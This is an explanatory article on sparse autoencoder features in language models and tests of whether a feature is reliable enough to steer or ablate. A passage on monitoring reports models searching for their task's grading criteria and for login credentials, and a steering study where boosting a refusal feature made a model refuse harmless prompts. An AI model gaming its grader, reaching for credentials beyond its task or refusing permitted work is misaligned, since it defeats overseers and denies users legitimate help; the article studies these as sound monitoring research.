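# Criteria for deciding whether an internal feature of a neural network is trustworthy enough to intervene on

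## What a learned feature is and how people act on it

Interpretability research looks for human-readable structure inside neural networks. One of its main tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to express a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Many features become active on something recognisable, such as a particular bridge, a bug in program code, or a refusal of a request. Each feature also has a direction in the model's internal space, so an engineer can push the model along that direction and see what changes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers SAE features as tools for developing language models.

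A feature can have an accurate label and a large effect on a model's behavior and still be a poor choice to leave switched on. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that would make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests. They asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and noted which features were active while it refused (fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens). They then tried fixing candidates at a high value on 250 test prompts, and feature 22373 raised refusals most reliably. At the stronger of their two settings, the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused on one benchmark rose from 58% to 96%. But the model also refused many more harmless prompts, and its scores fell on tests of knowledge and arithmetic that have no obvious connection with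 refusal.

Most of the evidence on how to catch such problems beforehand comes from 2025 and 2026 studies of open models with at most about nine billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the numbers may not carry over to the largest ones.

### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model holds a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and each layer updates that vector. The vector's entries at a given layer are the model's activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector as a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector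 into logits, which are raw scores for each vocabulary item as the possible next token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Raising one logit by 1 while the others stay fixed multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector that an engineer adds halfway through the model stays there for the later layers unless one of them cancels it. Steering relies on this. The same linear structure means that single coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour identical. Anyone looking for meaning therefore has to look for directions in the space rather than single coordinates.

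A space may hold many more meaningful directions than it has dimensions. It holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if features outnumber dimensions, some must overlap, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can exploit this. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. When they were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. They call this packing superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is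 active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to unpack the overlapping directions again. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, and their recipe is the standard one. An encoder computes an activation value zᵢ for every feature i from the model's activation vector x:

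zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, b is another bias, and the m features together are the dictionary. Training minimises this loss, averaged over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₘ‖dₘ‖)

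The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term, an L1 penalty, penalises feature activity, so that most features are zero on most tokens, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every activation value and lengthening every direction to compensate. In all three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

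Later designs change how the SAE limits activity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, cover the main ones:

- A ReLU SAE follows the formulas above. The penalty that keeps most features off also shrinks the values of those that are on.
- A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero.
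- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input.
- A BatchTopK SAE spreads its budget over a whole batch of inputs, so that some get more active features than others, and switches to an estimated threshold once training is over.

### A small example

This example, with invented numbers and labels, uses a model with three-dimensional activations and a dictionary of four features. The decoder bias b is zero, and the activation on one token is x = (2.7, 0.7, 0.2).

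| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Value on x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refusal | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.75, 0) | −0.175 | 2.0 |
| legal language | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.25, 0) | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| cookery | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| French text | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 0 |

For "refusal" the encoder computes 2.7 − 0.525 − 0.175 = 2.0. For "cookery" it gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero. Two features are active, and the reconstruction is

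x̂ = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 0.8, 0)

The reconstruction error is x − x̂ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Its squared length is 0.06, and with λ = 0.1 the loss on this token is 0.06 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.36. The 0.2 in the last coordinate is a weak cookery signal that fell under the encoder's bias. So besides noise, the error can contain signals that the model uses and the dictionary missed.

### Steering, clamping and ablation

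To steer the example toward refusal, an engineer raises the first value. One way is addition, x′ = x + αd, where d is the feature's decoder direction and α the strength. The other is clamping, which fixes the value at a chosen number c whatever it was before:

x′ = x + (c − z)d

Clamping "refusal" to 5 gives (5.7, 0.7, 0.2). Ablation is clamping to zero, and gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.2).

Addition and clamping can change a feature in opposite directions when it is already active. If its value in some context is 8, clamping to 5 lowers it, so the same clamp value amplifies the feature in most places and suppresses it in a few. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses addition for this reason. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, also tries a variant that clamps only where the current value is below the target.

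Both formulas start from x, so they keep the reconstruction error. Changing the feature's value, running the decoder and passing its output to the next layer would drop that error. In the example, ablating "refusal" that way produces (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first coordinate is now 0.1 too low, the second is 0.1 too high, and the cookery signal has gone. If the model's behaviour changed, nobody could tell whether the missing feature or the missing error was responsible. Even an edit that leaves every feature unchanged would move the activation from (2.7, 0.7, 0.2) to (2.6, 0.8, 0), which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues list null edits among the controls for an intervention. The error in this invented example is tiny, but in a real SAE that explains 65% of the variance, the error holds the other 35%, and dropping it is a large intervention in its own right.

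Templeton et al. and O'Brien et al. both keep the reconstruction error. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) instead replaces the activation with the decoder's output, so its steered runs mix the effect of the feature with the effect of losing the error.

Intervention strengths are also hard to compare between papers. For Templeton and colleagues, a factor of 10 means ten times the feature's highest recorded value. For Arad and colleagues, it means ten times the largest activation value on the current prompt. O'Brien and colleagues give the raw activation value instead. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its natural range to see anything interesting, and they suspect this was because related features that are normally active alongside it stayed off. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating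 one token.

The example also shows where side effects come from. Suppose a later layer detects legal language by projecting the stream onto (0.6, 0.8, 0). Clamping "refusal" to 5 raises this projection from 2.18 to 3.98, even though the edit did not change the legal feature, whose SAE activation is still 1.0. The increase of 1.8 is the strength of the edit (3) times the overlap between the two directions (0.6). Duan uses this first-order approximation to explain why steering features with many close neighbours should cause more side effects.

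### Monitoring is a different use from control

People use features to monitor a model, steer it, or remove something by ablation. Monitoring requires only the feature's activation value. The 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview describes selecting features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming a task's score) and recording each feature's highest value on sampled training transcripts. The pipeline flagged a transcript when that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Another Claude model clustered the flagged transcripts, the pipeline discarded those where the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the worst of the rest. In one such transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria.

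Steering and ablation need more evidence, because they depend on how the feature affects everything downstream. A feature can respond faithfully to a concept but have little influence on the output. On a pair of example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much ablating it mattered. They treated influence as a separate claim that needed its own experiment. They established what one feature responds to by showing that it was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on typing errors in English prose. To test its influence, they clamped it to three times its maximum on a prompt with correct code, and the model produced a made-up error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on code with a real bug, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

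A feature's effect on behavior can also be the opposite of what its label suggests. Anthropic's team steered with an "unsafe and risky code" feature on a transcript where the model had been searching for login credentials. Amplifying the feature suppressed the search, often because the model stopped and refused. Steering against the feature also reduced the search, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means. An engineer who trusted the label would have expected amplification to increase the search. The feature was still informative as a monitor, since it was active through much of the episode and peaked when the model proposed reading another program's memory.

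### Four outcomes of an intervention

An intervention has to do what its user wants, do it reliably, leave the model's other behavior unchanged and keep the text readable. It can meet some of these requirements and fail others, and studies measure them in different ways.

The simplest measure of an intervention is the size of its intended effect. For a refusal feature, this is the increase in refusals of unsafe prompts. Where no behavioural test exists, researchers use the model's output scores, or logits, instead. Duan measures the length of the vector of logit changes and averages it over contexts. This average measures how much the intervention changed the model's output, but not whether the change was the intended one.

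Effect consistency is how similar the direction of an intervention's effect is across contexts. Duan calls it stability and computes it by averaging the cosines between the logit change in each context and the average logit change. This differs from seed stability, which is whether a feature reappears when someone retrains the SAE. The signed score averages the cosines as they are, while the unsigned score averages their absolute values. For example, if an intervention changes two logits by (1, 0) in one context and by (−0.5, 0) in another, the average change is (0.25, 0) and the cosines are 1 and −1. The signed score is then 0, but the unsigned score is 1, the maximum, even though the intervention pushes the model in opposite directions. Duan's screening trials mainly use the unsigned score, but the signed score is more suitable when the goal is to suppress a behaviour.

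Side effects are changes outside the target. Duan measures them with collateral spread, which counts how many of a fixed panel of frequently active features in a later layer change by more than 0.05, then divides by the size of the logit effect so that strong interventions don't score worse merely for being strong. This takes little compute, but a change in a feature doesn't necessarily harm users. Phi-3 Mini's refusals of harmless prompts are the kind of side effect that matters to whoever deploys the model, and only behavioural trials reveal them.

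Fluency is whether the steered text is still coherent. Arad and colleagues measure it by perplexity, which is low when a second language model assigns high probability to each successive token. One feature in their study promotes words about hair. At a moderate strength, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at a high strength it just repeated "hair". Counting hair words alone would favour the second text, so they choose the strength with the highest ratio of on-topic words to perplexity. Perplexity can still miss this kind of failure, because endless repetition of one word is easy to predict.

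### Why every test is indirect

There is no list of a model's real features to check a learned feature against, and it isn't clear what such a list would contain. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and found none fully satisfactory. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it admits odd mixtures like "cat plus car". The second, any property that people can understand, is too narrow because a network may use concepts that people lack. They settled for the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

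The training loss doesn't show which directions the model uses either. In the example above, the reconstruction (2.6, 0.8, 0) is 2 parts "refusal" plus 1 part "legal language". A dictionary with the direction (0, 1, 0) instead of the legal one would rebuild the same vector from 2.6 parts of (1, 0, 0) and 0.8 parts of (0, 1, 0), also with two active features. The L1 penalty is lower for the original dictionary, at 3.0 against 3.4, but a lower penalty isn't evidence that the model uses that pair of directions.

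Researchers can compare learned features with true ones only on synthetic data, where they create the true ones themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Random directions only crudely approximate what a language model learns, so the percentages may not transfer. The experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and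 still miss most of the true features.

A successful intervention does not prove that the model normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction had two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first to the second and changed the model's answer by a route the unedited model did not use. Conversely, ablating a feature the model does use may change nothing if the model has redundant pathways.

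For someone who only wants to control behaviour, this is less damaging than it sounds. A direction can be useful for control even if the story about its role in the model is wrong. But each test then checks only one consequence that a trustworthy feature ought to have, and passing one says little about the others. It makes sense to run the cheap tests on everything and save the expensive ones for the survivors:

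1. Count how often the feature is active. One pass over a body of text does this for the whole dictionary.
2. Retrain the SAE with a different random seed and look for a matching feature. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU per SAE for a two-billion-parameter model, a cost that tens of thousands of features share.
3. Look for the feature in dictionaries of other sizes, designs and training data.
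4. Score the written explanation, which takes repeated calls to a judge model for each feature.
5. Amplify and ablate the feature on sample prompts and measure the change in the output.
6. Run full behavioural trials, with safe prompts and unrelated benchmarks, at every strength under consideration.

This order assumes that someone is screening a whole dictionary. For a single candidate feature, the output score of Arad and colleagues belongs right after the count. The score is a quick version of the fifth test and takes one forward pass, while retraining still takes half a day of GPU time.

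## Removing features that are dead, too rare to judge or almost always active

The activation density of a feature is the fraction of tokens on which its value is above zero. Researchers can use it to rule out features before labeling them. If a feature stayed off throughout the sample, there are no examples to study. A feature that is on for a third of all tokens is unlikely to represent anything as narrow as a bridge or a bug in code.

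The densities in a dictionary add up to the average number of active features per token, so the average density is that number divided by the size of the dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary of 131,072 features on GPT-2 small, with 32 features active on each token. Its average density is 32/131,072, or one token in 4,096. Doubling the dictionary while keeping 32 active features per token would halve the average, so a density that is typical in one dictionary can be unusually high in another.

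Densities range over many powers of ten, so researchers plot them on a logarithmic axis. Gao and colleagues' histograms, which cover 15 million tokens, are roughly bell-shaped, with the features that are active on a large share of tokens in the right tail. The lowest density these histograms can show is about 7 in 100 million, which is one activation in 15 million tokens. Silent features have a measured density of zero, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, so they need to be counted separately. The leftmost bars contain features with one, two or three activations, and their exact positions depend mostly on chance.

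### Why features die during training

A dead feature is one that never fires over a set number of tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Gao and colleagues both used ten million tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that about 2% of features were dead in a dictionary of 1 million, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no precautions. With precautions, only 7% were dead in their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4.

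Dead features tend to stay dead because each training step adjusts a feature's weights according to how a small change in them would alter the loss. If ReLU sets the feature's value to zero on every token, a small change doesn't affect the loss, so the weights stay the same. In a TopK dictionary, a feature with positive values can also be dead if k other features have larger values on every token.

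*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) found that many features are dead before training starts. In some layers, a few activation coordinates have a large value that barely changes from token to token. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. An untrained feature whose random encoder weight on that coordinate is 0.01 gets +10 from it on every token and is always on, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never on. Only a feature whose weight on that coordinate is close to zero can respond to the text.

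They measure the offset by γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the variation is roughly Gaussian, the share of features that ReLU silences at the start is

share dead = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4.26 is the constant for a check on 100,000 tokens. At γ = 1 this is one feature in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, it is 39%. The limit is 50%, because about half of all random weight vectors point against the offset. Competition makes things worse in a TopK dictionary. When the offset is huge the same k features win everywhere, so a dictionary of 8,192 features with k = 64 can start with 99.2% dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial dead share was 0.82 for deaths by ReLU and 0.89 for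 deaths by competition.

There are several remedies:

- Resampling periodically gives dead latents new weights that point toward activations the SAE reconstructs badly.
- An auxiliary loss gives dead latents something to learn from. Gao and colleagues' version uses the 512 or so dead latents with the highest values to reconstruct the error x − x̂, and adds the squared shortfall to the main loss with a weight of about 1/32. This costs about 10% more computation.
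- Tied initialisation starts each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction.
- Mean-centring starts the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations, which removes the offset.

The right remedy for dead features depends on why they are dead. When Simon and colleagues trained on a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training with no remedy, about 25% with the auxiliary loss and almost none with mean-centring. The auxiliary loss also applies ReLU, so it cannot revive a feature whose input to ReLU is always negative. In the genomic model Evo1, four directions carry 99% of the variance, and about 58% of features stayed dead even with centring. Rescaling the directions to equal variance fixed this.

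Dead latents are easier to avoid in language models, and Simon and colleagues found a setting with none for every language model they tried. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of latents are dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, and close to zero with a training constraint that needs neither resampling nor an auxiliary loss. Dead latents are still a problem in very sparse dictionaries. In an SAE study of a weather model, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), the sparser dictionaries took much longer to lose their dead latents, and some never lost them all, even with an auxiliary loss. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, found that some latents counted as dead still fired, though very rarely, in dictionaries with 15 active features per input.

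### Whether dead latents discredit the survivors

A high dead fraction is bad for a dictionary's coverage. If 70% of a 32,000-feature dictionary is dead, at most 9,600 features are left, and these may have to merge concepts that a fuller dictionary would separate. Simon and colleagues saw something similar in ESM3. A mean-centred dictionary of 2,048 features matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts well, while an uncentred one four times as large matched only 73.

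A dictionary with many dead features can still contain good ones. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from a dictionary in which 65% of the features were dead, yet nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge.

A dictionary in which many features die can even have better surviving features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights while training a TopK SAE on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. They counted a feature as alive if its encoder and decoder directions were at least slightly aligned, regardless of its activations. The survivors reappeared under retraining far more often than features from a dictionary trained without the penalty. Steering with them also worked better, with a judge model scoring 13.0% of steered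 texts as closer to the feature's concept, compared with 6.3% without the penalty.

The evidence for the steering gain is weaker than it appears because Jedryszek and Crook steered only features with a valid written explanation. Of the 300 features they drew from each dictionary, this included all the unpenalised ones but only 185 of the penalised ones. If the other 115 had all failed, the success rate for penalised features would be 8.0%, and chance could explain the remaining gap.

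The two results are compatible because the features died for different reasons. An offset kills features according to their random starting weights, regardless of what they might have learned. A weight penalty probably kills the weakly used ones, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of its benefit comes from reaching a sensible dictionary size. The dead fraction is useful for choosing between dictionaries, but for judging a single live feature it is little more than a reason to ask how the dictionary was trained.

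### How much text a rare feature needs

If a feature has density p and tokens are independent, the chance that it stays silent over N tokens is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

A feature with a density of one in a million has a 37% chance (1/e) of not activating over a million tokens. An engineer who deleted every feature that was inactive in that sample would delete more than a third of such features. Over three million tokens the chance falls to 5%, so zero activations in a sample of that size bound the density below one in a million at 95% confidence. In general, the bound for N tokens is 3/N. A feature that meets the ten-million-token rule for dead latents could therefore still have a density of up to 3 in ten million at the same confidence level.

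Judging a feature requires more than one activation. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 activations to build a simple explanation of a feature and another 16 to test it. If a feature activates on one token in a million, collecting 32 activations with 95% probability takes about 42 million tokens. Small counts also give poor estimates of density. Five activations in a million tokens are compatible with any true density from about 1.6 to 11.7 per million.

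All these figures are too optimistic, because tokens are not independent. A document that mentions a bridge once will probably mention it again. Suppose documents are 1,000 tokens long and a feature with a density of one in a million activates ten times in each document where it appears, so that it appears in one document in 10,000. A million tokens contain 1,000 documents, so the chance that the feature never activates in them is about 90%, compared with 37% if tokens were independent. At three million tokens the chance is still 74%, and the 95% bound requires 30 million. Clusters of ten reduce the effective sample size to a tenth of the nominal size, and 32 activations might come from only three or four documents, which is weak evidence for a general label.

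Tokens from the same document are not fully independent evidence of how often a feature is active, and counting documents instead of tokens avoids much of this problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures a feature's frequency by document when comparing datasets. Short excerpts from many documents also give more independent evidence than the same number of tokens from a few long ones.

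Sampling more text does not help if it is the wrong kind of text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature whose top examples from an open dataset suggested that it was specifically about making bombs. In prompts that the team wrote by hand, usernames containing "bomb", a line of code and a bomb emoji activated it about as strongly. Similarly, a feature that rarely or never activates on web text may be common in conversations with a chatbot, so a density measured on web text may not hold there.

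### Are dense features artefacts?

Dense features are usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, while the average feature in a dictionary may be active on only one token in several thousand. For some years researchers suspected that training produced dense features by mistake, and Anthropic had often assumed that their activations were noise. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes choosing an older SAE design for a steering project, partly because of concern about very high-frequency features in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

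Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why training allows dense features. The usual sparsity penalty for a JumpReLU SAE depends only on average density, so nothing discourages a dense feature that improves reconstruction. A dictionary of 100 features that are each active on 1% of tokens gets the same penalty as one with a single feature active on 50.5% and 99 features active on 0.5%. The researchers added a penalty that rises with the square of the density. It largely eliminated dense features from dictionaries for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but made reconstruction slightly worse. Explanation scores fell as density rose, but the researchers doubted whether removing dense features was the right aim, since the new penalty might just split one uninterpretable dense feature into several rarer but equally uninterpretable ones.

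In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested the theory that dense features are an artefact of training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features instead. If training itself produced dense features, they should have come back in both cases. They came back in the control, but hardly any appeared after the dense subspace was removed. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

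This is good evidence that dense features come from something in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses them. The control matched the number of directions but not their share of the variance, and an SAE might learn dense features for whichever directions vary most, as Gao and colleagues had suggested for dictionaries with very many active features. Variance explains a few dense features at most, however, because when Sun and colleagues checked, one pair reconstructed most of the direction of greatest variance, while the others lay mostly outside the top five such directions.

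Most of the densest features come in opposite pairs. A feature's value cannot be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two features that point in opposite directions. To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine between two features' encoder weights by the cosine between their decoder directions. A feature's score is its highest product with any other feature, so cosines of −0.97 and −0.98 would give a score of 0.95. Most features with a density above 30% score over 0.9.

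Gao and colleagues noticed such pairs in 2024 and guessed that optimisation had failed, with one feature cancelling false activations of the other. Cancelling requires both features to be active on the same token. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that paired features are never active together, which favours the explanation that they share a line.

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six classes, each with an automatic test:

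| Class | What the features track | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The topic currently under discussion, whatever it is | Over 75% of changes under steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token; some regulate the model's confidence | Over 0.2 of the encoder weights' norm lies in the 10 weakest directions of the unembedding |
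| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Part of speech predicts activity with an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) above 0.75 |
| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine with that direction above 0.75 |

The classes cover less than half of the dense features, and their cutoffs, though reasonable, are judgement calls. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining features may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Anthropic had a similar success rate with a related kind of dictionary of 30 million features, finding plausible meanings for six of the ten densest. Many of those concerned grammar or tokenisation. The title of Sun and colleagues' paper therefore slightly overstates its evidence. Dense features as a group are not an accident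 of training, but any given one may still be uninterpretable.

### Using a dense feature for a targeted edit

A feature that tracks a real signal can still be a bad place to intervene if it is active too rarely or too often. Ablation changes the activation only on tokens where the feature is active. In answers of 500 tokens, that is about one token in every twenty answers at a density of one in 10,000, and 150 tokens in every answer at 30%. Steering by addition adds the same vector at every token it is applied to, so a low density does not limit how many tokens it changes. If the feature is dense, the added vector also distorts information that the feature's direction already carries on many of those tokens.

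Ablating one feature of an opposite pair is misleading because it removes only part of the signal. Suppose a position signal runs from −3 early in a text to +3 late in it, with one feature for the negative values and another for the positive ones. Ablating the "late" feature turns +3 into 0 and leaves −3 unchanged, so late positions now look like middle ones. In their steering trials, Sun and colleagues first removed the pair's whole subspace and then added the vector they wanted.

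What a context-binding feature represents changes from text to text. One pair in layer 12 of Gemma 2 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered along such pairs and asked a judge model which feature's example passages the output resembled. For the eleven best pairs, the judge was undecided 2 to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. An engineer who labelled the feature from casino documents would therefore get a different effect when steering with it on other texts.

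A nullspace feature could cause problems an engineer might not think to check for. Ablating one pair of these features made the model's predictions more confident. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the model's normalisation step, which suggests that the pair works by rescaling the output scores.

An individual dense feature may also be an arbitrary choice of axis. The workshop paper found that training with different random seeds produces much the same dense subspace but different individual features within it. To change a broad property like position or confidence, it is therefore better to edit the subspace than a single feature. For an edit meant to affect one topic or behaviour, excluding dense features is sensible even though they are not artefacts.

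### Which density limits are defensible

An engineer can reasonably exclude a feature that never fired, provided they state how much text they tested it on and what kind. Without activations, there is nothing to explain and no natural range from which to choose a steering strength.

Requiring a minimum number of activations, spread over separate documents, is also defensible because the later tests need examples. Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten activating passages to get a label, and Gao and colleagues' 32 activations would be a stricter minimum. Before discarding a feature that falls short, researchers should test it on more text, preferably text chosen to activate it, because features for dangerous requests may well be rare in ordinary documents.

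A fixed minimum density, such as one activation per million tokens, is a convention. If two dictionaries have the same number of features active per token, the cutoff removes more features from the larger one because its average density is lower. Rare features do deserve some suspicion. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that the features that fail to reappear under retraining are mostly rare ones that respond to the surface form of words. But retraining is a more direct test for this instability than a density cutoff.

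The 10% ceiling is a sensible default for targeted edits, but the exact number is arbitrary. Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet features in layer 25 that all do the same kind of work, yet 21 were above 10% and 93 were below it. A feature at 9% therefore needs as much scrutiny as one at 11%.

The density band a study samples can also affect what it finds. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) first compared the most and least stable features of a protein-structure model at matched densities. The matching put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost nothing was clearly interpretable, so the comparison showed no difference. The study then sampled 150 features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of density, and 141 of them passed its screen. That range is a reasonable place to look for interpretable features, but results from it do not describe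 the whole dictionary.

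## Checking that the feature reappears when training is repeated

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are generated from a seed unrelated to the language model. If a feature reflects something in the model's activations, a second SAE trained on the same activations from a different seed should learn it too. Seed stability is how often this happens.

Steering with a stored vector has the same effect whether or not another seed would have found the feature, but reappearance still matters for predicting that effect on new prompts. Engineers usually pick a vector because of what they think it represents, and they rely on that interpretation when they expect the effect to hold on untested prompts. If only one seed in twenty produces the feature, the interpretation is more likely to be about the SAE than about the model.

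### The procedure

1. Retrain the SAE on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. Scale every decoder direction to length 1, so that the dot product of two directions is their cosine.
3. Find each original feature's best partner in the new dictionary.
4. Count the feature as having reappeared if the cosine is at least 0.7.
5. Repeat with more seeds, and divide the number of reappearances by the number of reruns.

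The third step is necessary because features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Two matching methods are common. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the one that has the highest cosine, so several features can share a partner. Hungarian matching gives every feature a different partner and maximizes the total cosine. Suppose feature A₁ has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with B₁ and B₂, while A₂ has cosines of 0.85 and 0.3. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with B₁. Hungarian matching pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.3.

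The choice of matching method rarely matters in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods produced nearly identical sets of matched features. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute.

Four measures are in use:

- **Mean max cosine** is the average, over all features, of the highest cosine with any feature in the other dictionary.
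- **The Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC)** is the average absolute cosine between partners under Hungarian matching.
- **The shared fraction** is the share of features for which encoder weights and decoder directions lead to the same partner, with both cosines at 0.7 or more.
- **The reappearance rate** is the share of reruns in which one particular feature finds a match.

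Only the reappearance rate describes a single feature. The averages can also be misleading about how many features are stable. If half of a dictionary's features have a cosine similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the mean is 0.8, but only half pass the threshold.

A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard for an intervention. The angle between the two vectors is then about 46 degrees, and the partner's component perpendicular to the original direction (0.71) is slightly larger than its parallel component (0.70). Steering with the two vectors could therefore have quite different effects, so it helps to record the cosine itself and to check that the partners are active on the same tokens. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, made this check on small Pythia models. The activations of matched features had a median correlation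 of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. As they acknowledge, features that respond to the same inputs may still play different causal roles.

### How much of a dictionary comes back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two TopK SAEs with 131,000 features, trained from different seeds on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. For SAEs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the overlap was 42%. Adding more seeds increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

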